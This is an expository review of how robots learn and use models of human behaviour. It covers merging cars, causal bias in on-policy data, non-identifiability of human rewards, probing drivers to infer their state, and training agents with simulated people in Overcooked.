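Better predictions did not always give better plans, because the planner looked only a few steps ahead. The theory-of-mind model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a good deal, so the robot merged in front of her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging loses 2 points over those few steps and gains 5 points later. With an accurate model, the planner calculates only the loss and waits. With a model that wrongly predicts the driver will slow down, it might calculate a gain of 1, so it merges and ends up 3 points ahead because the two errors cancel. In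 another task the errors could just as easily add up, and a merge that scores well under the researchers' reward may not be what anybody wants on a public road.

A model's accuracy can also make no difference to which plan the robot chooses. In an earlier version of the study, the robot started behind the driver and tried to get her to move out of its lane. Most wrong predictions still had her moving out of the way, so they led to the right plan. The researchers designed the merging task so that predicting the robot's influence would matter.

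Models trained on the original driver were also tested with the altered ones, and the theory-of-mind model generally transferred better. But three of the alterations slowed the driver and made merging ahead easier, which explains part of this robustness.

These tests used simulated drivers instead of real people, so the ranking of the methods depends on how closely those drivers resemble people. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to perform best eventually in most settings, given enough of the right data. The on-policy failure is easier to generalise. Any agent that avoids an action because its model predicts no benefit will gather no evidence about that action, whoever the partner is.

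### How a small error grows

A model can be accurate on its test data and still fail when a planner runs it forward. Suppose it predicts the driver's next action wrongly with probability ε in situations like those it trained on. Over T steps, one might expect about εT mistakes. But a wrong prediction puts the simulated cars in positions that no recorded car occupied, and in the worst case every later prediction is wrong too. A mistake at the first step then spoils all T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

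ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the horizon. With ε at 1%, the bound is 0.55 wrong steps for a horizon of 10 and 12.75 for a horizon of 50. Without compounding, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.5.

A model that recovers from its mistakes keeps its error closer to εT, but it can learn to recover only if its training data include the situations that follow mistakes. This is the main argument for alternating between fitting the model and collecting on-policy data. Running the model during training may also help. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) compared behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions one at a time, with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which repeatedly runs the model and adjusts it until the results resemble real driving. The second method had the smaller position error after ten simulated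 seconds, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

### Seeing a merge and making one

On-policy data can mislead even when they contain plenty of merges, because the robot chose when to merge. Suppose it meets 500 courteous drivers and 500 hurried ones, and can roughly tell them apart from how they approach:

| Driver | Encounters | Robot merged ahead | Driver yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
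| Courteous | 500 | 450 | 405 (90%) |
| Hurried | 500 | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 415 (83%) |

A model that doesn't take the type of driver into account learns that 83% of drivers yield to a merge. But if the robot merged ahead of everybody, only 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% would yield. The difference lies in how each calculation weights the types:

P(yield | merge) = Σ P(yield | merge, type) × P(type | merge)

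P(yield | do(merge)) = Σ P(yield | merge, type) × P(type)

The "do" notation comes from causal theory and means that someone imposes the action whatever the circumstances. The first probability describes merges that the old policy made, 90% of which were in front of courteous drivers. The second describes a policy that always merges.

The mistake can reverse the decision. With the rewards used earlier (1 for a completed merge, −2 for an aborted one and 0 for waiting), merging has a higher expected reward than waiting if more than two-thirds of drivers yield. At 83%, the expected reward is 0.49, so the new policy merges every time, but the true value is −0.35. The new policy's additional merges have the worst results, because they are in front of the 50 courteous and 450 hurried drivers that the old policy had not tried to merge in front of, and only 27% of those will yield.

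If the records include the type of driver, an analyst can calculate the 55% from them. *CausalVAD* (2026) builds adjustments of this kind into a driving system, for example to separate a car's reaction to other traffic from its reaction to the shape of the road. It is hard to know what to adjust for. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that such systems take these factors from learned features or a preset list, with no outside check on whether they are causes. No adjustment could recover the 20% if the robot had never merged in front of a hurried driver.

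Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) state in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that records contain outcomes only for actions somebody took, so a model may fail to predict the response to an action nobody took, even if it accepts that action as input. Predicting that response requires either an experiment or an explicit causal assumption.

### Predictors that know too much

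A related bias comes from how engineers give a robot's plan to a prediction model. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, distinguish *conditional* prediction, which treats the planned trajectory as observed, from *interventional* prediction, which treats it as imposed. In recorded traffic, a driver usually accelerates hard into a junction only when the other car is already giving way. A conditional model given such a plan therefore predicts that the other car will yield.

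They demonstrated this with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths crossed. The human-driven car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the robot would normally have yielded. Instead it planned to accelerate to 10 metres per second. The conditional distribution predicted that the human driver would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the robot carried out the plan, some drivers did not yield, and those who did began braking much later than predicted. The conditional prediction describes drivers who know the robot's whole plan in advance.

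The error here comes from letting the robot's later movements affect predictions about earlier moments, not from a hidden type of driver. What a robot does between two and six seconds from now can't affect what another driver does in the next two seconds. Tang and colleagues used this fact to test Trajectron++, a well-known prediction model, on real driving data. They measured how much each part of the robot's future trajectory improved predictions for those first two seconds, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among inputs.

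The average credit, measured as position error, was 0.0148 for the robot's first two seconds of movement, 0.0049 for the next two and 0.0044 for the last two. Closing the channel through which the later movements leaked in reduced the last two figures to zero. However, knowing the robot's trajectory improved the leaky version's likelihood score, a standard measure, by 13.4%, compared with 4.8% for the corrected version. A benchmark that used only this measure would rank the leaky version higher, even though it is riskier to plan with.

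The test could be too strict where the data leave out a cue that drivers had. For example, a driver who sees a turn signal knows what the other car is about to do. If the recordings don't include turn signals, the other car's later trajectory partly stands in for them.

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in a model built at Waymo, a self-driving car company. The model predicts every road user's movement half a second at a time, basing each prediction only on what the others have already done. Revealing another road user's trajectory one step at a time improved the main accuracy score by 3.7%. Revealing the whole trajectory in advance improved it by 8.2%, but largely through predictions that made no sense as reactions. For example, a robot car stopped behind another car might evaluate a plan to drive forward. In the data, the rear car moves off because the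 front car has moved, so a model given the plan in advance predicts that the front car will get out of the way. If the robot car acted on that prediction, it would hit the car in front.

Step-by-step prediction gets the order of events right but doesn't correct for hidden causes, and Seff and colleagues don't claim that it does. Applied to the 1,000 invented drivers without a record of their type, it would still predict that 83% yield.

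*INTERACT* (2026) reports that most prediction models do not account for the robot car's plan and still help interactive planning only marginally. It adapts an existing step-by-step model to account for the plan without retraining the model.

### A walking aid that never met its user

Learned human models are also useful when people's response to the robot is not the main difficulty. In *Learn to adapt to human walking*, Chalvatzaki, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2019) built a controller for a robotic rollator, a wheeled walking frame. The controller was meant to keep the frame just in front of a patient, as if she were pushing it, even when she let go of the handles.

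The data came from a geriatric hospital in Heidelberg, where 14 patients with mild to moderate walking difficulties used an unpowered version of the walking frame. One neural network learned to predict a patient's position and velocity over the next ten time steps, a little over a quarter of a second. A second network predicted how far ahead of the patient the frame should be, which depends closely on the patient's stride length. A third, the policy, first learned to copy how the frame had moved when patients pushed it.

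The policy then improved by practice. At each step, the controller sampled 50 possible velocities from the policy, added random noise, simulated where each would take the frame, and carried out the first action of the best sequence. It also added noise to the frame's estimated position so that the policy would learn to recover from drifting. Every ten steps, about the time of one leg swing, it retrained the policy on the data it had just gathered. Looking more than ten steps ahead made the results worse because the errors in the predicted walk grew.

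Chalvatzaki and colleagues tested the controller on 2,000 frames of data, about a minute of walking, from a patient whose data they had not used in training. The root-mean-square difference between its position and that of the real walking frame was 0.18 metres, compared with 0.27 for a planner without the learned policy and 0.96 for the policy that only copied. A model-free method failed to learn from so little data.

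The test used a recording of a patient walking, so her gait couldn't change in response to the robot. If the controller had let the frame drift too close, a patient using the frame might have shortened her stride or grabbed the handles. The motion model couldn't have predicted this either, because it doesn't take the robot's action as an input. The study shows that a learned model can help a robot follow someone's gait with very little data. To find out how patients respond to a powered frame, the researchers would have to collect data with the motors on.

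### Gathering data for a merging car

The manoeuvres most worth testing are those where the predicted response determines which of two plans the agent chooses. A merging car could vary how early it starts to move over, how small a gap it accepts, and whether it continues or pulls back when the other driver doesn't react. One way to find these manoeuvres is to fit a theory-of-mind model and a black-box model to the existing recordings and look for cases where their predictions differ. The two models in the 2019 comparison made different predictions about merging ahead before either had any interaction data.

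The car should then choose between whole manoeuvres at random, with known probabilities, because small random changes to the steering, like the noise in the rollator's velocities, would rarely produce a merge. For safety, engineers can limit the choice to manoeuvres that leave the car able to avoid a collision even if the driver does nothing. They can start with large gaps and slight movements towards the lane marking, and try firmer merges on a closed track with drivers who have agreed to take part. To measure adaptation, the engineers would instead need to keep each group of drivers on one policy for weeks and compare the groups.

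Some outcomes are too dangerous to produce deliberately and are rare in recordings, because drivers usually prevent them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing video-prediction models on scenes from up to two seconds before real crashes, and the models often generated a future with no crash. The paper addressed this by adding accident footage to the training data. It also describes safe staged tests, in which a safety operator drove a van slowly towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. Such tests provide no data on how pedestrians respond, because a dummy can't react to the van. Adding accident footage makes crashes more common in the training data than on the road, and Ma and colleagues point out that the probabilities from a model trained this way need recalibrating.

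For each encounter, the log should record what the car and the driver could each see, what the car planned and did, how and when the driver responded, how the encounter ended, and which policy version was running. It should also record when a safety operator took over, because then nobody knows whether the driver would have yielded. Ma and colleagues would also record the assumptions behind the decision and whether the car recovered from any mistake.

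The log also needs the probability with which the car chose its action. Suppose that, in the invented example, the car had merged at random with probability 0.9 in front of courteous drivers and 0.1 in front of hurried ones. An analyst can divide each group's yields by the probability of the merges that produced them:

405/0.9 + 10/0.1 = 550 out of 1,000, or 55%.

This gives the right answer without a record of each driver's type. But each hurried driver who yields counts as ten, so if 14 had yielded by chance instead of 10, the estimate would have been 59%. Keeping every probability well above zero makes the estimate more stable.

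Engineers should refit the model when the policy changes substantially, or when new sensors, traffic rules or places may make the old data unreliable. Between refits, they can keep comparing its predictions with new encounters and refit if the errors grow. The comparison has to use what people did after each prediction. In *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing* (2026), a robot's model fitted a person's recent movements well, but the person then didn't follow the path it predicted. Engineers should also track errors on merges separately, because if the car mostly waits, its average error can stay low while its predictions about merging get worse. If two models fit these data equally well but predict different responses elsewhere, more encounters of the same kind won't show which is right.

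## Why the data may not determine the human model

Every morning a nurse takes the long corridor from her ward to the hospital pharmacy, although a shorter one also leads there. She may prefer the long corridor because it has windows, or she may want the quickest route and wrongly believe that the door to the short corridor is locked. A delivery robot that has watched her for a hundred mornings can predict her route equally well under either explanation, but the right way to help her depends on which one is true. The robot should leave her alone if she likes the windows, but tell her the door is open if she thinks it is locked.

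Suppose both explanations give a 98% probability that she takes the long corridor. Each time she takes it, Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities of the two explanations unchanged, so another hundred mornings would not settle which is right. The human model is not *identifiable* from this kind of data, meaning that even an unlimited amount of it would not single out one model.

The same action can even fit opposite goals if the person's beliefs differ. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet instead of folding. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that he is unlikely to beat her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. Her reward functions in the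 two cases are exact negatives of each other.

### Three absurd explanations that fit everything

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner captures all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the policy she follows. The result assumes the observer knows π in every situation, so it doesn't depend on gaps in the data.

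By the theorem, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Consider a driver who brakes too late and hits the kerb. Three extreme pairs fit this and everything else she does:

| Planner | Reward function | Explanation of the late braking | What would help her |
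|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted to brake late | Nothing, as she already has all she wants |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always picks what she wants least | Preventing whatever she is about to do |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | She would brake late whatever she wanted | Nothing, as no outcome matters to her |

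Caution can't protect an agent that has to act without any assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the agent does, under some possible reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst choice could ever lose.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not exclude them

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out these three absurd pairs, because they are among the simplest that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. For any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, and this takes only one short instruction. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three absurd pairs are close to that minimum, because each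 consists of the policy's program plus a few lines, such as "give reward 1 if the action is the one the policy chooses".

A realistic planner-reward pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, shifts what people will pay for an item. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would have to include such details.

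A second difficulty would remain even if an engineer found the realistic pair. Reversing the sign of the reward function, and having the planner reverse it back before use, gives a pair that fits equally well and is hardly any longer. The engineer therefore can't use simplicity to tell what the driver wants from the exact opposite. The result does depend on the programming language. A language with the realistic pair built in would make that pair the shortest, but its designer would already have to know which pair was realistic.

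### Modest assumptions about people

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Nobody who saw the driver hit the kerb would think she had meant to. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions, called *normative assumptions*, that they did not learn from observation alone. They see "no reason for despair", because a few such assumptions, together with enough data, may determine the rest of the human model.

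Very weak assumptions rule out the absurd pairs. If drivers don't want to hit kerbs, the fully rational pair is ruled out. If people want something and usually do better than chance at getting it, so are the other two. But these assumptions don't show whether the driver misjudged the distance or enjoys braking hard. An engineer also can't test an assumption on the records that made it necessary, because every pair that fits those records predicts the same behaviour in them.

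The theorem therefore matters less for a robot that only has to predict people in familiar situations. A self-driving car doesn't need to infer why a driver brakes late to leave room for her. The explanation matters if the car is meant to help her, or if something changes that would affect a misjudgement but not a preference, such as a new display showing her distance from the kerb.

### What remains open once the planner is fixed

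Most methods assume a planner, usually noisy rationality, and estimate the rest. Economists face the same problem when they infer what people want from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys results from both economics and machine learning. It shows that, even with noisy rationality, behaviour does not determine the reward function, the person's beliefs about what her actions lead to, and her discount factor all at once. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, a policy consists of 20 free numbers, while the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it come to 321 by Rawat and Rust's count.

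If the beliefs and the discount factor are known, many reward functions still fit. For any function h that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r(s, a), where E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states that may come next. Suppose a driver can go home through a tunnel or by a bridge road that passes the riverside. One model says that she doesn't care about the riverside. Another gives her a bonus of 5γ for taking the bridge road and charges her 5 when she leaves the riverside one step later. After discounting, the charge cancels the bonus exactly, so both models predict the same choices.

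If the city then reroutes the bridge road so that it leads straight home, the driver no longer passes the riverside. The second model still includes the bonus for taking the bridge road, but the charge no longer applies. It now predicts that she will favour that road, while the first model predicts no such change. Both models fit the old records equally well, so an engineer could not have used those records to choose between them.

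This example also suggests a remedy, which is to watch the same person under different conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that a person's behavior in two environments determines the reward function up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. The proof assumes the planner is known, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose theorem holds however many environments the observer sees.

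An analyst who knows the reward function can estimate beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who can be assumed to want to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, an analyst can infer from the directions of the players' serves how they think each serve affects their chance of winning. Tian and colleagues could likewise estimate beliefs about the robot arm because they had set the targets themselves.

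Other recent work tries to recover less than the full reward function. Rawat and Rust report that some predictions about new conditions, but not all, are the same for every reward function that fits the data. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a leader and a follower, and seeks any reward function that gives the follower nearly the same best responses as the true one. Even this can be impossible if the leader and the follower each keep to one policy throughout the data.

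### Are people still learning, or have the willing ones finished?

Adaptation also creates ambiguity. Suppose a warehouse robot recommends a route to the same workers in each round, and 20% of them follow it in the first round and 60% in the second. Everyone could be learning at a rate of 0.5, so that after each round half of those who don't yet follow the robot start to. Or 40% of the workers could have switched at once, while the remaining 40% never will.

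| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone learning at rate 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 40% switched at once, 40% never will | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Two rounds with a million workers would give the same 20% and 60%, only more precisely. The reason is clear from the adaptability *a* in the model of Nikolaidis and colleagues, the probability that a person switches after a disagreement. If everyone is learning, each of the workers who refused at first has *a* = 0.5. In the mixture, half of them have *a* = 1 and half have *a* = 0. After n chances to switch, the share of all workers who still refuse is

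0.8 × the average of (1 − a)ⁿ.

With n = 1, this depends only on the average value of *a*, which is 0.5 in both cases. With n = 2, it is 20% if everyone is learning and 40% in the mixture.

To tell the two models apart, the engineers therefore need a third round with the same people. A few people are enough if the engineers track them individually. Suppose they follow five workers who refused in the second round. If the population is a mixture, all five will refuse again, but if everyone is learning, the probability of that is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

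Total figures are less reliable because people may leave. If half of the workers who will never switch quit before the third round, the share of followers among those remaining rises from 60% to 75%, which could easily be mistaken for learning. Whether people are learning or are a fixed mixture of followers and people who will never switch also affects what the robot should do. Repeating its recommendation helps if people are still learning, but with a fixed mixture it only irritates those who have made up their minds.

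### How much a wrong model damages the inferred reward

No human model will be exactly right, so designers need to know how much harm a small error does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first prove that the harm can be large. For any task with continuous actions, any recordings and any assumed model, they can construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state, but whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

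The construction works because any exact value of a continuous action, such as a steering angle of 3.217 degrees, has almost no probability. Hong and colleagues change the imagined person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings. This hardly affects her overall behaviour, but it makes those recordings most likely under a reward function far from the one the robot infers. They consider such a person contrived and unlikely in practice.

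Their main result is more encouraging. It assumes that the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters θ, has a single peak and curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D.

D measures how much the person's behaviour differs from what the model predicts for someone with her true reward function, averaged over the states she visits. Halving D halves the limit on the error in the inferred reward, so improving the model should improve the inference. This result depends on an assumption that fails in some simple navigation problems, where raising a reward makes an action less attractive at first and then more attractive.

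The phrase "with her true reward function" limits how engineers can use this result. Suppose the nurse wants the quickest route and thinks the short corridor is locked. A model that assumes she knows the door is open predicts that someone who wants the quickest route will take the short corridor, so D is large. But the same model fits her behaviour perfectly once it wrongly infers that she likes windows, so a good fit is no evidence that D is small. Hong and colleagues also set ambiguity aside by assuming that the data would single out the true reward function if the model were correct.

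They derive limits on D for particular biases. If a person's beliefs about the effects of her actions are wrong by at most Δ, then D is at most 2|A|R_max·Δ/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, γ = 0.95 and Δ = 0.01, the limit is 40, which is far too loose to guarantee an accurate reward. The experiments are more informative than this limit for problems with long horizons.

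In simulated grids, some demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping and others cared too much about nearby rewards. The error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally as their behaviour moved away from the model. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that inferred the pad's position from their play became steadily more accurate as its model moved from near-perfect play towards theirs. However, the "true" human behaviour came from a network fitted to all ten players together, and the only unknown was the pad's position. The test shows that refining a model can help when the form of the goal is known.

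Assuming the wrong kind of bias can do more damage. Using simulated people, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a robot inferred rewards far less accurately when it wrongly assumed noisy rationality than when it knew the person's type of irrationality. In one of their examples, a person who sees at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't notice a better one further away. A noisily rational person would do this only if the nearby reward were almost as good, so the robot overestimates how much she likes the nearby reward.

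### Learning people's biases from data

If assuming the wrong bias is so harmful, a robot might learn the biases instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long a task will take, but a robot that assumes they favor short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

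Shah and colleagues replaced the assumed planner with a neural network that can learn many ways of planning, and tested it on simulated people with various biases in a navigation task. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This alone was not enough, because in every task, someone who perfectly maximises a reward function behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative. So they also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the robot knows the reward function in some of the tasks.

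Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but this benefit was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network that approximates planning. Shah and colleagues concluded that robots will need to combine learning with known facts about human biases. Better networks could reduce the loss, but extra assumptions would still be necessary. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still describes the problem as underdetermined unless one assumes a correct link between rewards and behaviour. It cites work that estimates a person's noise level or beliefs from tasks with known rewards, and a study that judged people's driving skill by assuming they didn't want to hit obstacles.

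### Nudging a driver to find out who she is

Instead of waiting for informative behaviour, a robot can provoke it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner for a car that tests whether the driver beside it is attentive or distracted. At each step the car's reward is

(uncertainty before − uncertainty after) + λ × (reward for driving well),

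where the uncertainty is the entropy of its belief about the driver, and λ sets how much ordinary driving, including safety, counts. The car predicts how each type of driver would react to each plan and favours plans that would make them react differently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the car stays in its lane, both types of driver keep their speed, so the car learns nothing about which type she is. If it edges over, an attentive driver brakes 90% of the time and a distracted one 20%. Seeing her brake raises the probability that she is attentive to 82%, and seeing her hold her speed lowers it to 11%. On average, the uncertainty falls to about 0.6 bits, so edging over gains about 0.4 bits of information.

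The planner found three probes: edging into the driver's lane, braking slightly in front of her, and inching into an intersection. To test them, Sadigh and colleagues had eight people aged 21 to 26 drive in a simulator, sometimes paying attention to the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car gave the driver's true state a higher probability when it probed than when it only watched, for both attentive and distracted drivers (p < 0.0001). Averaged over both methods, it put the probability of "attentive" at 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. When the driver was distracted, the car returned to its lane, braked less or backed out of the intersection.

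The study shows that a car can get people to reveal a difference that passive observation mostly misses. Only eight people took part, and the very small p-values are probably due partly to counting many moments of the same drive as separate observations. The car also had to classify each driver as one of two types supplied by its designers, attentive or distracted. They had modelled distraction as giving less weight to avoiding collisions, so the car might have mistaken an attentive driver who deliberately refused to make room for a distracted one.

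Probing is most useful when the robot's own behaviour keeps people from showing their preferences. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulates a driver who wants to travel at 25 metres per second but is stuck behind an autonomous car that starts at 20. When the car only observed her, it estimated her preferred speed at 19.86, because she never had room to go faster. When it alternated five seconds of observing with five seconds of probing, its estimate reached 23.56 after 50 seconds. The car could then use the estimate to decide whether to slow down and block her so that she would move to the faster lane.

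Probing people also influences them, and some probes may even change the preference they are supposed to measure. A driver who brakes in response to a probe loses time and may be frightened, even if the car never needed to merge. Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver's type stays fixed, but they note that a defensive driver may become more aggressive when a car probes her. They did not test whether people accept being probed. If many cars probe, drivers may learn to ignore small movements towards their lane, which would make the probe less useful.

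### Other tasks, questions and several models at once

Watching people do several tasks avoids provoking them, but the tasks are hard to choose. They must differ enough that competing reward functions predict different behaviour. However, Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. A driver who is impatient on a motorway may be patient in a car park, so a robot that assumed the same planner in both could misread her in each. Observing several tasks also takes longer and intrudes on people's privacy in more places.

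For the nurse, the easiest remedy is probably to ask why she takes the long corridor. She could explain in a sentence what a hundred mornings of observation had left unclear. Questions work less well for a driver who is merging. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), which is about robots that estimate what people believe about them, calls direct questions intrusive and potentially inefficient. People are also unreliable judges of their own values and biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change the answers. The form of a question matters too. Lindner and El-Assady suggest that a novice who can't demonstrate a task well may still be able to judge someone else's attempt, given a suitable interface.

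A robot can also keep several models and choose an action that does well under all the plausible ones. Suppose the nurse gains 10 from using the short corridor if she wants speed, and loses 1 from the interruption if the robot tells her about the door. The robot could instead close the long corridor for cleaning. She would then gain 10 if she wants speed but lose 10 if she likes the windows. If the two explanations are equally likely, telling her is worth 4 on average and closing the corridor is worth 0. Telling her is the best choice whenever the probability that she is mistaken about the door is between 10% and 90%, so the robot can help without knowing which explanation is right.

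Keeping several models takes more computation, because the robot must predict the person's response to each plan under every model. The true explanation may also not be among these models. If the nurse takes the long corridor to avoid a colleague, she will keep taking it after the robot tells her about the door, and the robot will become confident that she likes the windows.

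## Training on a simulated person and testing with real people

Reinforcement learning usually needs more practice than people can provide. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained their agents for a billion steps of a game based on Overcooked. People played at five steps a second, so an agent that practised with a person would have needed more than six years of nonstop play. Designers therefore let the agent practise with a simulated person, built from the fitted human model, and use real people only to provide data and test the trained agent.

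### The training loop

For the merging car, the loop has five steps:

1. Engineers put the fitted human model into a traffic simulator. At each step, the simulator draws the driver's action from the model's probabilities and computes where both vehicles go next.
2. The car's current policy drives in the simulator for many short episodes, called *rollouts*, while the computer records the states, actions and rewards.
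3. A learning algorithm changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more likely. The car then drives again with the new policy, and the computer repeats this thousands of times.
4. The engineers try the policy with real drivers, within safety limits, and record how the drivers respond.
5. They refit the human model with the new records included and start again.

A simple way to check the model is to compare the policy's score in the simulator with its score on the road. If the policy averages 12 points per merge in the simulator and 7 with real drivers, the model overestimates how favorably drivers respond to this policy, however well it fits the old records.

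### How training exploits the model's errors

The score with the simulated person is usually higher than the score with real people. Training favours the actions with the highest estimated value, and an estimate may be high because of an error in the model. Suppose a car has 100 possible plans, all truly worth 5, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which is about 10 on average, but the plan is still worth only 5. With ten plans, the highest estimate would average about 8, so a more thorough search widens the gap even though the model is no less accurate.

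The errors are largest for actions that the data barely cover. Suppose engineers fit three human models to the same records. Waiting for a gap, the car's usual action, has a value of 5 under all three models. A pushy merge, which no car has tried, has values of 10, 9 and −20. A policy trained on only the first or second model will push. But the average value of pushing across the three models is about −0.3, and the worst is −20, so a policy that maximises either the average or the worst-case value will wait.

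Averaging and worst-case planning can lead to different choices. If the pessimistic model had predicted −3 instead of −20, the average would be about 5.3 and the car would push in, while under worst-case planning it would still wait. Planning for the worst case protects better against disaster, but one badly fitted model can then rule out a good action. Neither approach helps if all the models contain the same mistake, such as the assumption that the driver has seen the car. To find out which model is right, the engineers still have to deliberately test a milder version of the merge.

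A simulated person may also have faults that real people don't, especially as small prediction errors compound. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained simulated cooks to imitate people playing Overcooked. These cooks sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. An agent that practises with such a cook could learn to wait for the cook to move aside, which would fail with a person who is also waiting.

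### Practising with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues wanted to know whether training with even a crude human model is better than *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play had produced agents that competed successfully against experts at Go, a competitive game in which an opponent's mistakes help the agent. But in a cooperative game, a partner's mistakes hurt them both. In one example, an agent aims for a shared reward of 8 because it assumes its partner will choose well, but the pair earn only 1 when the partner chooses differently.

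The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in half. They used one half to fit the imitation model that served as the agent's training partner, and the other half to fit a second imitation model, the *proxy*, which stood in for a new person in tests. The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the proxy. The agent trained with the first imitation model did much better with the proxy, though not as well as an agent trained with the proxy itself.

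Planning was more fragile than reinforcement learning. A planner worked well with the proxy when it had the proxy's exact policy. When it used the practice partner's policy to predict the proxy instead, the planner and proxy got stuck in loops, even though both models came from the same kind of data.

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and paired each of them with one of three agents in all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and an agent trained with a small population of other agents (p < 0.01). It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two.

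This advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents. In the smallest kitchen, for instance, those agents always carried soup along one path, even when somebody was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. The proxy couldn't learn this, so the simulated test exaggerated the benefit of human data. The agent trained with the human model couldn't learn to take advantage of people's adaptation either, because that model never adapted.

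Another possible explanation is that the agent may have benefited from practising in more varied situations, because an imitation model acts more randomly than a self-play partner. This could be true whether or not the model resembled people. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely but acknowledged that enough variety might recover most of the performance lost with self-play.

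### Varied partners and no human data

Strouse and colleagues tested the effect of variety among training partners with a method called *fictitious co-play*. They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points, and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. The starting points led to different habits, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise around a counter, and the versions differed in skill. A new agent then practised with all 96 partners.

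When the new agent practised only with fully trained partners, without the less skilled ones, its deliveries per game with a proxy for human play fell from 10.6 to 4.7. The number of partners mattered less than their range of skill. Starting from 4 agents instead of 32 gave 8.4 deliveries, and starting from 128 gave 10.8.

In the user study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, with agents and kitchens in random order. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent made significantly more deliveries than teams with an agent that had practised with an imitation model of people (t(1707) = 7.8, p < 0.001). People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, though barely significantly (p = 0.047). The imitation model learned from 12,000 recorded steps per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in the 2019 study, but it performed better than the 2019 model in three kitchens and worse in two.

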